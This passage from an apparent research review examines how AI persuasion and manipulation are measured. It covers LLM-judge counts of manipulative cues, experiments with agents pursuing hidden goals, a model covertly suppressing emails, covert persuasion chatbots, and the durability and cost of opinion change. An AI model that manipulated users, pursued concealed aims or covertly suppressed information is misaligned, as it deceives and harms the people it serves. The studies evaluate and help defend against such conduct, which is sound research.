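| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The paper reports these results as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people flipped under explicit steering and 175 didn't, so the odds were 327/175 ≈ 1.87. With the cards, the odds were 153/282 ≈ 0.54. The odds ratio is therefore 3.44, even though the share of people who flipped didn't quite double.

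In policy and finance, both versions of the model beat the cards on both measures of belief. In health, explicit steering flipped more beliefs than the cards did but was no better at strengthening them. Non-explicit steering was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs (odds ratio 0.73).

The choice of control group explains much of this pattern. The odds ratio for strengthening under explicit steering was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health, which makes the model look effective in finance but not in health. Yet a larger share of people strengthened their belief after talking to the model in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The odds ratio was lower in health because the cards shown to the control group were far more effective there than in finance. Akbulut's team suggests that people may have found the health cards more appealing because they were presented as reviews by other users.

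The model also seems to have behaved differently in health. Under non-explicit steering, participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and they found it more repetitive. The researchers think its built-in safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to its instructions. If so, a single score for the model would not show this difference.

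The model had less effect on behaviour than on beliefs. In the policy studies, 34% of people signed a petition on the intended side after reading the cards, and about 40% did after talking to the model. This partly repeats the belief result, because the researchers offered each person only the petition that matched their final view. In finance, the share who staked their bonus rose from 52% to 60% under non-explicit steering and 62% under explicit steering. The other four behavioural measures showed no significant difference from the cards.

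Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants made more commitments but strengthened their beliefs less often. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings from one country may not hold in another. That is plausible, but these tests don't establish it, because they pool the conditions instead of comparing the model with the cards within each country. If people in one country sign more petitions regardless of what they read, outcomes will differ between countries even if the model's effect is identical. The policy topics also differed, including farm subsidies in India and high-speed rail in the UK.

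### How the researchers counted cues

To measure propensity, an LLM judge searched the model's responses for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, vilifying an out-group, sowing doubt about the user's perception, and sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user. The researchers used the judge only for the policy studies because they had validated it only on that subject. The list doesn't include hidden goals or invented statistics, although both would count against a persuader under the study's definition.

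In the first of three checks, Akbulut's team tested the judge on clear examples labelled by outside experts, and it was right 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the responses that contained a cue, and 92.8% of the responses it flagged did contain one. The second check used harder cases, mostly responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and the judge's accuracy against human labels fell to 57.3%.

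In the third check, experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with lay labellers was slightly below zero. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge captured something more stable than lay opinion. It could equally mean that the definitions are too vague for anyone to label hard cases consistently.

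The judge found cues in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Its errors would have to differ greatly between the two conditions to produce a gap that large, but the exact percentages are less certain than the gap itself. The 30.3% figure also partly measures how well the model follows instructions, since the prompt told it to use the cues, so the 8.8% figure is closer to what most people would mean by a propensity.

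Simulated participants produced much higher rates, 64.5% and 22.3%. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated and real people behave differently in conversation. Researchers could also prompt the model more aggressively because there were no real participants to protect. A developer who relied on simulated users would have reported more than twice the propensity seen with real people.

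### Do manipulative cues work?

The DeepMind results don't support counting cues as a substitute for a human trial that tests whether they change minds. In the policy studies, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two prompts. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it may seem. The difference in flips was about 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 10, so the extra cues could have had a moderate effect. Explicit steering also did significantly better than non-explicit steering on one outcome in finance and two in health, the two domains where nobody had counted cues.

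The researchers also correlated individual cues with outcomes in the policy studies. People were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it vilified an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These correlations are exploratory, aren't corrected for the number of tests, and don't show causation. A model might turn to fear or guilt when it is already failing to persuade someone, which would make the cue look ineffective even if it helped a little. A tester could measure a cue's effect by randomly allowing or forbidding it while leaving the other cues alone.

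Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, did something close to this. They gave 233 participants hypothetical financial or emotional problems and one of three AI agents: a neutral one, one with a hidden goal, or one with both a hidden goal and established psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden goal alone and 41.5% with the tactics added, compared with 12.8% with the neutral agent. The financial scenarios showed the same pattern, with rates of about 60% for both manipulative agents.

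The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the tactics. They seemed to make the manipulation easier to spot in the financial scenarios, where 29% of people who met the agent with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose agent had only a hidden goal. Most participants in every group still found their agent helpful.

Automated detectors of manipulation are no better at predicting changed minds. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In most cases, the model was pursuing a hidden incentive. The researchers tested nine scores from earlier work on detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and eight had no significant correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. The way the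 study measured belief change may partly explain these results. It counted movement in either direction, so someone who moved away from the model's advice counted the same as someone who accepted it.

For now, a tester who cares about both harms has to measure both. A low cue count doesn't show that a model has little influence. And if process harm matters in its own right, a model's attempts to frighten users count as harm even when they have little effect on beliefs.

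### What people think they are talking to

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, communication scholars Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that short-term opinion trials treat a conversation as a stimulus that produces a response. They say persuasion also depends on what people believe about the machine. Someone who thinks a chatbot draws on all available knowledge may defer to it, while someone who thinks its makers are politically biased may resist before reading any argument. Few experiments measure these beliefs.

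Their examples come from transcripts of DebunkBot, a chatbot that Costello and colleagues used in a 2024 experiment to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some users attributed human failings to it, such as being naive enough to believe whatever people told it, although researchers usually expect people to trust a machine more when it seems human. One user refused to engage for a different reason, writing, "I can't argue with a computer." The examples come from people who resisted, so they show that these reactions occur, but not how common they are or how much they reduce the average effect.

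Wardle and colleagues also ask what the treatment is in such a trial. DebunkBot wrote 1.4 million words from a single paragraph-long prompt, often using counselling techniques from motivational interviewing that the prompt didn't mention. The effect might come from the prompt, the model, or the way each user steered the conversation.

Despite these objections, random assignment means that a trial's average effect is still correct for the people who took part, whatever they think of AI. It may be wrong for a population that sees chatbots differently. There is also some evidence that beliefs about the machine aren't essential to the effect. The title of a 2025 paper by Boissin and colleagues, which Wardle's team cites, reports that conversational AI reduces conspiracy beliefs "even when perceived as human".

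Wardle and colleagues accept that trials are valuable for detecting persuasive effects and suggest adding interviews, transcript analysis and surveys taken before the conversation. The surveys would be the easiest to add to an existing trial. A tester could ask people what they think a chatbot knows and whose interests it serves, then check whether the persuasive effect varies with their answers.

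### Can anyone still compare two models?

Critics can reply that people who choose or regulate models need to compare them, which requires some common score. A hospital choosing between two chatbots gets little help from hearing that everything depends on context. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call for far more testing in real settings but also note that benchmarks let evaluators compare models on the same tasks. The DeepMind study tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so it can't show whether that model is more manipulative than its rivals.

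Models' persuasiveness can vary between settings without changing how they rank. Suppose model A moves people 5 points in health and 12 in finance, while model B moves them 3 and 10. Both models are much more persuasive in finance, but A leads by 2 points in each domain. A common score fails only if the ranking changes between settings, or if the gap between models varies so much that the average is misleading, and researchers can't test for either by studying one model.

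*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) compared six models in six simulated settings. For each of the first five settings, it ranked the models by how much they manipulated when the prompt permitted it. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, close to zero, and the correlation was negative for four of the ten pairs of settings. For example, the model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when selling products.

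The sixth setting was an email inbox in which the model had a hidden instruction to suppress messages on certain topics. When permitted to suppress messages, Llama 3.3 70B suppressed more of them than any other model, while Claude Opus 4.7 suppressed almost none. Yet Llama had told the fewest lies of the six models when bargaining.

This is fairly strong evidence against judging a model's manipulativeness from a single task. It is weaker evidence against a general tendency to manipulate, because six models are too few to estimate a correlation well. The settings also measured different things. The debate score measured how far AI jurors changed their beliefs, which is a kind of efficacy, while the sales score counted false or misleading answers, which is a propensity. A model could score high on one and low on the other even within one setting. No people took part, so we also don't know whether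 rankings by effect on real listeners would be equally unstable.

A common scale has its own weaknesses. *CogManip* (2026) scores 13 models for manipulation across 15 strategies, using simulated users and an AI judge. The models are easy to compare this way, but the scores measure how a model behaves, not whether it changes anyone's mind. Shen and colleagues compared two models on real people by repeating their study with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 participants. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.8 points, compared with 15.7 for GPT-4o. The two models may be equally influential in this setting, but the averages again ignore direction, so ordinary inconsistency in people's answers could account for much of both.

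The two sides can compromise if testers agree on a standard set of encounters instead of a single score. Testers would use the same topics, kinds of participants, prompts and control group for every model, and report the results separately for each setting. The hospital could then compare the two chatbots on health alone.

This would be expensive. Repeating the DeepMind design separately for ten models would take about 101,000 people. But the information cards don't involve a model, so all ten tests could share one control group if they ran at the same time, cutting the total to about 71,000. That is slightly fewer people than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited for their *Science* study.

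## Whether changed opinions last and lead to action

Most trials of AI persuasion measure opinions minutes after the conversation ends, but people who worry about AI persuasion are usually concerned with later, more consequential effects, such as a vote, a donation or a belief still held a year later. Testers who rely on the quick measure assume that a model which changes opinions more will also produce larger lasting changes and get more people to act. Most of the evidence on that assumption comes from two sets of British experiments from 2026, run by overlapping teams, and their results seem at first to conflict.

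### Signing a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, released in April 2026, covers two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants discussed a real campaign with a leading AI model, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. The model had instructions to get them to sign the campaign's petition without revealing that aim. The control group chatted about a topic such as recycling instead. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address, which went to the real campaign. Anyone who started signing but did not finish counted as not having signed.

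The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Other acts also increased, though some only slightly. In the first experiment, people gave the organization behind the petition an extra 8 pence from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They could also raise money for it by clicking a screen up to 100 times, and the conversations added 2.3 clicks. The increase in clicks was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition, on child poverty.

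For each version of the persuader, the researchers calculated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it, to see whether the two were correlated. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of persuasive prompt) and 0.18 across the eight versions in the second (one for each persuasion strategy).

The prompt that told the model to supply facts about the issue best shows the mismatch between changing opinions and getting people to sign. In the first experiment, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other prompts, but the effects on signing were about the same (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, it was again among the best strategies for changing opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they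 would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

Versions that participants said they learned more from also changed opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. But the correlations between self-rated learning and signing were slightly negative (−0.15 and −0.16).

Part of the explanation may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions moved mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Someone who already agrees strongly has little room to move on an opinion scale, but may not have signed anything yet. A trial that measured only opinions would count that person as unpersuaded even if they went on to sign. The researchers concluded that the scale's upper limit alone couldn't produce this pattern.

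### How much a missing correlation shows

A correlation across 15 points is very imprecise. The usual method transforms r with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which gives a quantity with a standard error of about

1 / √(n − 3)

The 95% interval is about −0.47 to 0.55 for r = 0.05 (n = 15) and −0.60 to 0.79 for r = 0.18 (n = 8). Pooling the two experiments gives a correlation of about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one.

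Noise makes the true relationship even harder to see, because each of the effects is itself an estimate. The researchers' test for differences in signing among the eight strategies gave a chi-squared value of 22.42 on 7 degrees of freedom. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate ratio of observed variance to error variance, so the reliability of the signing effects is roughly

1 − 7/22.42 ≈ 0.69

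The first experiment had about 430 people per version, compared with 1,000 in the second. If the true differences between versions were equally large in both, the reliability in the first would be about 0.48. By the attenuation formula, a true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.33, well inside the interval, even if the opinion effects had a reliability of 0.9. The formula is only a guide here, because the same participants supplied both outcomes and the errors in the two outcomes may be related.

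The data make a close match between the two effects unlikely, so a tester can't assume that ranking persuaders by how much they change opinions also ranks them by how much action they produce.

The effect sizes are better evidence than a correlation across a handful of data points. Across the eight strategies, the effect on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and for some strategies it was not significant. Yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. A persuader can therefore get people to act while barely changing what they say they think.

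Choosing the wrong strategy made a modest practical difference. A campaign that picked its prompt by opinion change would probably have chosen the information prompt, and its signing rate would have been 7.5 points lower than with the best prompt. A regulator could make a more serious mistake by clearing a model because it barely moved opinions.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, compares AI with people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three measured how much participants' opinions on British policy proposals changed after a text conversation with a human or an AI. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had.

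| Persuader | Selection, preparation and pay | Opinion change compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, with the issues a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| Selected members of the public | The best of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
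| Elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in major international contests; they chose the issues and had about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI | A prompt to use facts and evidence | About 13 points |

The coaching let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect on listeners rose by only 1.0 point, which wasn't significant, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

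The AI normally sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters had averaged 54 words and taken 95 seconds to reply. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Information is therefore the most likely source of the AI's lead, but the researchers restricted length and speed together and didn't vary the number of claims on its own. Slow replies may also have given listeners more time to think of objections.

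The interface made a difference of about 4 points, as much as the AI's entire lead over the best human group. A developer that tests a model in a chat window and then deploys it by text message, with short replies and delays, would be relying on a score obtained under rather different conditions.

The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a British company that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

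The canvassers worked in an unfamiliar medium where they couldn't use their voices or faces, so the result doesn't show that AI would outperform them on a doorstep.

### Why both results can be true

The AI beat professionals at both changing opinions and raising money, but in the petition experiments, changing opinions and getting signatures did not go together. The results may differ because the first comparison is between AI and people, who differ a great deal, while the second is among versions of AI that all got similar numbers of signatures. A persuader that writes fluently, answers immediately and knows a lot may do better at almost everything than one that doesn't. Among persuaders that share those strengths, what changes an opinion can still differ from what gets a signature.

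The comparison with the canvassers also can't establish a correlation, because it has only two persuaders and a straight line always fits two points perfectly. The AI had a little under twice the canvassers' effect on opinions and more than three times their effect on donations, so the gaps weren't proportional.

More importantly, the researchers gave the AI different instructions for the two tasks. For opinions, they told it to provide facts about the issue. For donations, they told it to explain what a gift would achieve, a strategy they had chosen because of the petition experiments. If they had used the opinion prompt for donations too, the AI's lead might have been smaller. The donation result shows that a model can be good at both tasks, but it doesn't show that the model's opinion score would have predicted how much money it raised.

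Facts may not have been the main reason people donated. Participants rated the AI furthest above the canvassers on helping them plan how to act (15.0 points higher on a 100-point scale) and drawing them into commitments (12.6 points). The prompt asked the AI to explain the impact of a donation, but its advantage on that was smaller, at 10.3 points. Since people rated the AI higher on everything, these ratings may partly reflect a general good impression. Nobody held the fundraising AI to human length and speed, so it isn't known whether its lead over the canvassers would vanish too.

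A score for action should therefore measure the action itself, using the prompt that a campaign or scammer would use to get it. Even then, signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus take little effort or money, so these results are weak evidence about large donations and even weaker evidence about voting.

### What is left months later

Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* were contacted again in September 2026. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people answered, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4).

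Politeness probably doesn't explain the 1.9 points that remained, since participants answered the survey months after anyone had argued with them. The 11 points that disappeared are harder to interpret. Some were presumably real changes of mind that faded, but a follow-up can't distinguish those from answers that were never sincere.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), the DebunkBot experiment mentioned earlier, found much more durable effects. GPT-4 Turbo argued against people's evidence for a conspiracy theory they believed. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group. Two months later, the estimated change since the end of the conversation was 0.03 points (interval about −2.2 to 2.3). About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but the effect was still 12.7 points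 if all of them were assumed to have returned to their original belief.

The researchers corrected this study's data in September 2026. The main analyses in the new archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), include 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 in the original abstract. The headline results are the same. There was a reduction of about 20%, and it was still present after two months.

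Results on political issues fall in between. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. In a smaller experiment before their main one, Velez and colleagues had people discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably.

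| Study | Subject | Time since conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory the person believed | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Chen and colleagues | College fees for immigrants | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | British policy proposals | 5–10 months | About 14% |

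These percentages depend on how opinions are scored. Chen and colleagues' 57% comes from an average of three questions on a five-point scale. When they counted only the share of people who supported the lower fees, the effect fell over time from about 13 percentage points to 5, so less than 40% remained.

The subject probably explains much of the difference in how long changed opinions last on conspiracy theories and on policy. A person who learns that a favourite piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is false may never hear a new defence of it, but will keep hearing both sides of an argument about immigration. This is a guess, because nobody has compared the two subjects in one long trial. Nobody knows how much of the conspiracy effect would remain after ten months, either.

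The political results suggest that effects fade quickly at first and more slowly later. If effects shrank to 40% of their size each month, only about 1% would remain after five months (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), but about 14% remained in the longest follow-up. Different models, issues and participants could also explain the difference.

Fading makes models harder to compare. Suppose two models differ by 5 points immediately after the conversation, which takes about 250 people per model to detect. If 14% of that difference remains, it is 0.7 points, and detecting it takes about

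6,300 / 0.7² ≈ 12,900 people per model

before allowing for anyone who doesn't come back. Regular trials can't realistically rank models by lasting effect. A tester could instead run a long follow-up on one or two models and use it as a rough discount for the others, on the assumption that their effects fade at similar rates.

How much fading matters depends on the outcome. A changed belief has to last to influence a vote next year, though a campaign could avoid this problem by talking to people the day before the election. In the fundraising experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. But the charity still kept the money from the first donation.

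An AI could also talk to people repeatedly, but researchers know very little about whether the effects of several conversations add up. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians discuss the same subject with an AI once a week for four weeks. People who began strongly convinced of their own arguments mostly stayed that way, although they often said the conversations had changed their views somewhat. This mismatch is another reason to distrust people's own reports of having been persuaded. The study had no group without these conversations, so it can't show which changes the AI caused.

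Research on older media suggests that better evidence will come slowly. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short partisan article or video can last up to a week. They concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of people to detect a cumulative effect from several articles or videos.

### People who aren't paid to listen

The researchers who ran the petition experiments note that paid participants give an AI captive attention, and that it may be difficult to get the public to engage in the same way. Ben Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) makes the argument in general terms. The total effect of a message is roughly

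people reached × average effect on each

and the first number varies far more than the second. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one.

In a field experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion about basic income had a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and those mentions had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings to raise the topic had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

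The effect may have faded with time. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose chats had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week, and 0.034 among everyone. People's own behaviour put them in these groups, so the comparison isn't a fair experiment, but it fits the idea that the effect of passing remarks wears off within days.

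In the smaller experiment on social media, the chatbot had a persuasion prompt much like the covert one, but participants had a financial incentive to discuss the subject. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as in ordinary use. So the weak result in ordinary use probably wasn't due to a weak prompt. It seems people lacked a reason to stay on the subject.

Even with so few mentions, users of the covert version were more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Pushing harder would put off more users. A chatbot that waited for users to raise politics would have few chances to persuade them. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote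 in about 0.01%.

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge descriptions of campaigns openly approaching voters. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether the voter would talk to a human or an AI. People found outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it aimed to persuade rather than inform, and when it used an AI rather than a human. Both also reduced trust in the organization responsible. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that this may limit how many people AI campaigns can reach. Their evidence on that point is weaker, because the AI label didn't consistently reduce willingness to take part, and nobody received a real invitation.

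Evidence about real actions outside paid studies is scarcer still. Velez and colleagues measured only opinions. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) studied the introduction of an AI writing tool on the petition website Change.org in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. The tool changed what people wrote but not how well their petitions did. This doesn't contradict the large effects on signing, because helping someone write a petition is different from persuading a reader to sign one.

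### The cost of persuading one voter

Chen and colleagues tried to measure exposure and persuasion together by estimating what a campaign would pay for each additional supporter. They spent $199.74 on adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot about politics, and 55 people wrote at least one message. They also tried offering people $1 to chat and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific. For comparison, they used the price of unskippable YouTube adverts.

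| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per additional supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an advert | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |
| Video advert | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |

The last column is the second divided by the third, so the chatbot's advantage depends on the assumed effects. In the survey experiment, a video and the chatbot had each raised support by about 5 points when measured a month later. Chen and colleagues assumed that outside the study the video would keep only 1% of its effect, while the chatbot would keep all of its own. The 1% was the lowest estimate among the 12 experts they asked, whose median estimate was 14%.

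Using the median for the video lowers its cost to about $7 per supporter, a tenth of the chatbot's. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot raises its cost through an unpaid advert to more than $500. That may be too high, since people who choose to start a conversation are presumably more attentive than people waiting for a video to end. But the claim that chatbots are cheaper depends on a discount that nobody has measured.

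The limit on how many people would take part is better supported. The advert offering $1 reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If half of all American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would have a conversation. With a 5-point effect, those conversations would gain 57,000 votes, which could decide a close election but is too few to count as mass persuasion.

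Low take-up also helps explain why there are so few field trials. Suppose 0.9% of people who see an advert for a chatbot talk to it, and doing so raises turnout among them by 5 percentage points. Showing people the advert then raises turnout by an average of about 0.045 percentage points. With turnout near 50%, detecting an effect that small would require nearly 20 million people in each group.

A researcher could avoid most of that by randomizing people only after they have chosen to open the chat. Half would get the persuasive chatbot and half a neutral one, and the researcher would check public voting records to see who voted. Detecting a 5-point difference in turnout would then take about 1,600 people per group. At Chen and colleagues' prices, recruiting both groups would cost roughly $12,000. The result would apply only to people who respond to such adverts, but they are the ones a campaign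 would reach.

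## Whether one score can describe a model's persuasiveness

A developer who says that model A is more persuasive than model B, without naming a subject or an audience, implies that A would win in most settings people care about. Sometimes giving each model a single score can't show which model wins in most settings. Suppose three models argue about three topics, and their order from best to worst is A, B, C on the first topic, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. A beats B on two of the three topics, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so any set of single scores would get at least one of these pairs wrong.

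Perrier explains that, under the representational theory of measurement, numbers can represent an attribute only if they preserve a consistent relation between the things compared, such as "is at least as capable as". Averaging over topics always produces a consistent order, but it assumes that a point of movement on one topic counts as much as a point on any other. The claim that model A is more persuasive than model B is safest when A does better in every setting that matters. Otherwise, the tester has to find out how much the order depends on the setting.

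### How far a score generalizes

The classical model, X = T + E, splits an observed score (X) into a true score (T) and a single error term (E). Generalizability theory divides that error by source. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, describes the theory as a way to assess how well a score from one set of conditions would carry over to others that the researcher finds equally acceptable.

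Three variances matter for persuasiveness. V_m is the variance between models in their true average effect over all relevant topics. V_mt is the model-by-topic variance, which is large if each model has its own strong and weak topics. V_e is the residual variance between individual people. If the tester divides the participants for each model among randomly chosen topics, the generalizability coefficient is

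G = V_m / (V_m + V_mt/n_topics + V_e/n_people)

where n_people is the number of participants per model. G runs from 0 to 1 and works like a reliability. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between models that would also appear with new topics and new people.

As an illustration, let V_m = 1, V_mt = 4 and V_e = 400, which correspond to standard deviations of 1, 2 and 20 points. With 4,000 people per model and 10 topics,

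G = 1 / (1 + 4/10 + 400/4,000) ≈ 0.67

With 100 topics, G rises to 0.88. If the variation is normally distributed, the test would rank two randomly chosen models correctly about 80% of the time with 10 topics and 89% of the time with 100. Recruiting ten times as many people for the same 10 topics would raise G only to 0.71. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits chatbots' brand recommendations, uses the same kind of calculation to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions or more models.

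Each further condition adds a term to the denominator of G. Suppose models also differ in how they respond to prompts, with a variance of 2, and the tester uses only one prompt. With 100 topics, G then falls from 0.88 to 1/(1 + 0.04 + 0.1 + 2) ≈ 0.32. Rerunning the test with that prompt would not reveal the problem. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* likewise warns that when an LLM is the judge, agreement between repeated runs shows only that a score generalizes to the same prompt and judge.

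### Four models, two issues and two prompts

These variances are invented, but a recent experiment allows a rough calculation for real models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested four models on 6,157 people in November 2025. Each model argued against the participant's existing view on one of two issues. It received either a plain instruction to persuade or the information prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. The control group watched an unrelated video.

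| Rise in the share of people on the AI's side, in percentage points | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For lower college fees for illegal immigrants | 31.4 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 19.1 |
| Against lower fees | 7.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| For a $15 minimum wage | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 16.2 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 |
| All four, plain prompt | 17.4 | 20.4 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
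| All four, information prompt | 20.3 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 13.7 |

Claude came first in three of the first four rows, and Grok came last in all four. If those rows count as four topics, the average over them has a G of about 0.85. That is encouraging, but with only four models the 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.99, and two American policy issues are not a random sample of what people argue about. Zaman and colleagues found almost no agreement between model rankings across simulated settings such as debating and selling. The order may be steadier in these four rows because only the argument changed, not the task or the scoring method.

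The prompt changed the models' ranking far more than the topic did. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. This probably wasn't due to chance, because GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the information prompt (12.7 points against 17.1) in an earlier experiment with 12,988 people. Chen, Kalla and Le had another model rate the November conversations and found that GPT-5 urged people to take concrete action, such as calling a representative, more often with the plain prompt. Opinions also moved further in conversations with more of this urging. The urging may not have caused the larger shifts, though, since a chatbot might suggest calling a representative only after the person agrees with it.

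Treating the two prompts, rather than the topics, as the source of error gives a G of zero. The models differed no more than would be expected from their different reactions to the prompts. But the estimate is very imprecise, with an interval that extends to about 0.93, because the data cover only four models and two prompts.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found similar uncertainty in a combined safety score for six models. It tested the models on four benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that break up a task or call a model several times. G was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the data could not show whether the combined score was worthless or very good.

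All of these coefficients apply to ranking the models. Estimating the size of a model's effect is harder, because some topics are easier for every model. All four models were much more persuasive when arguing for the lower fees than against them, perhaps because different people heard the two sides. Such differences cancel out when a tester ranks models on the same topics, but they affect a claim that Claude wins over 19 people in every 100. Accounting for them means adding the variance between topics, divided by the number of topics, to the formula's denominator. This lowers the coefficient for the first four rows from 0.85 to about 0.31.

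### Whether the scores reflect one trait

A high G shows that a model's average is stable, but the average could be a stable measure of something else, such as general capability or a habit of writing long replies. Latent factor models put numbers on the convergent and discriminant checks described earlier. They assume that a few unobserved traits, or factors, produce a model's results on many tests:

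x = Lf + e

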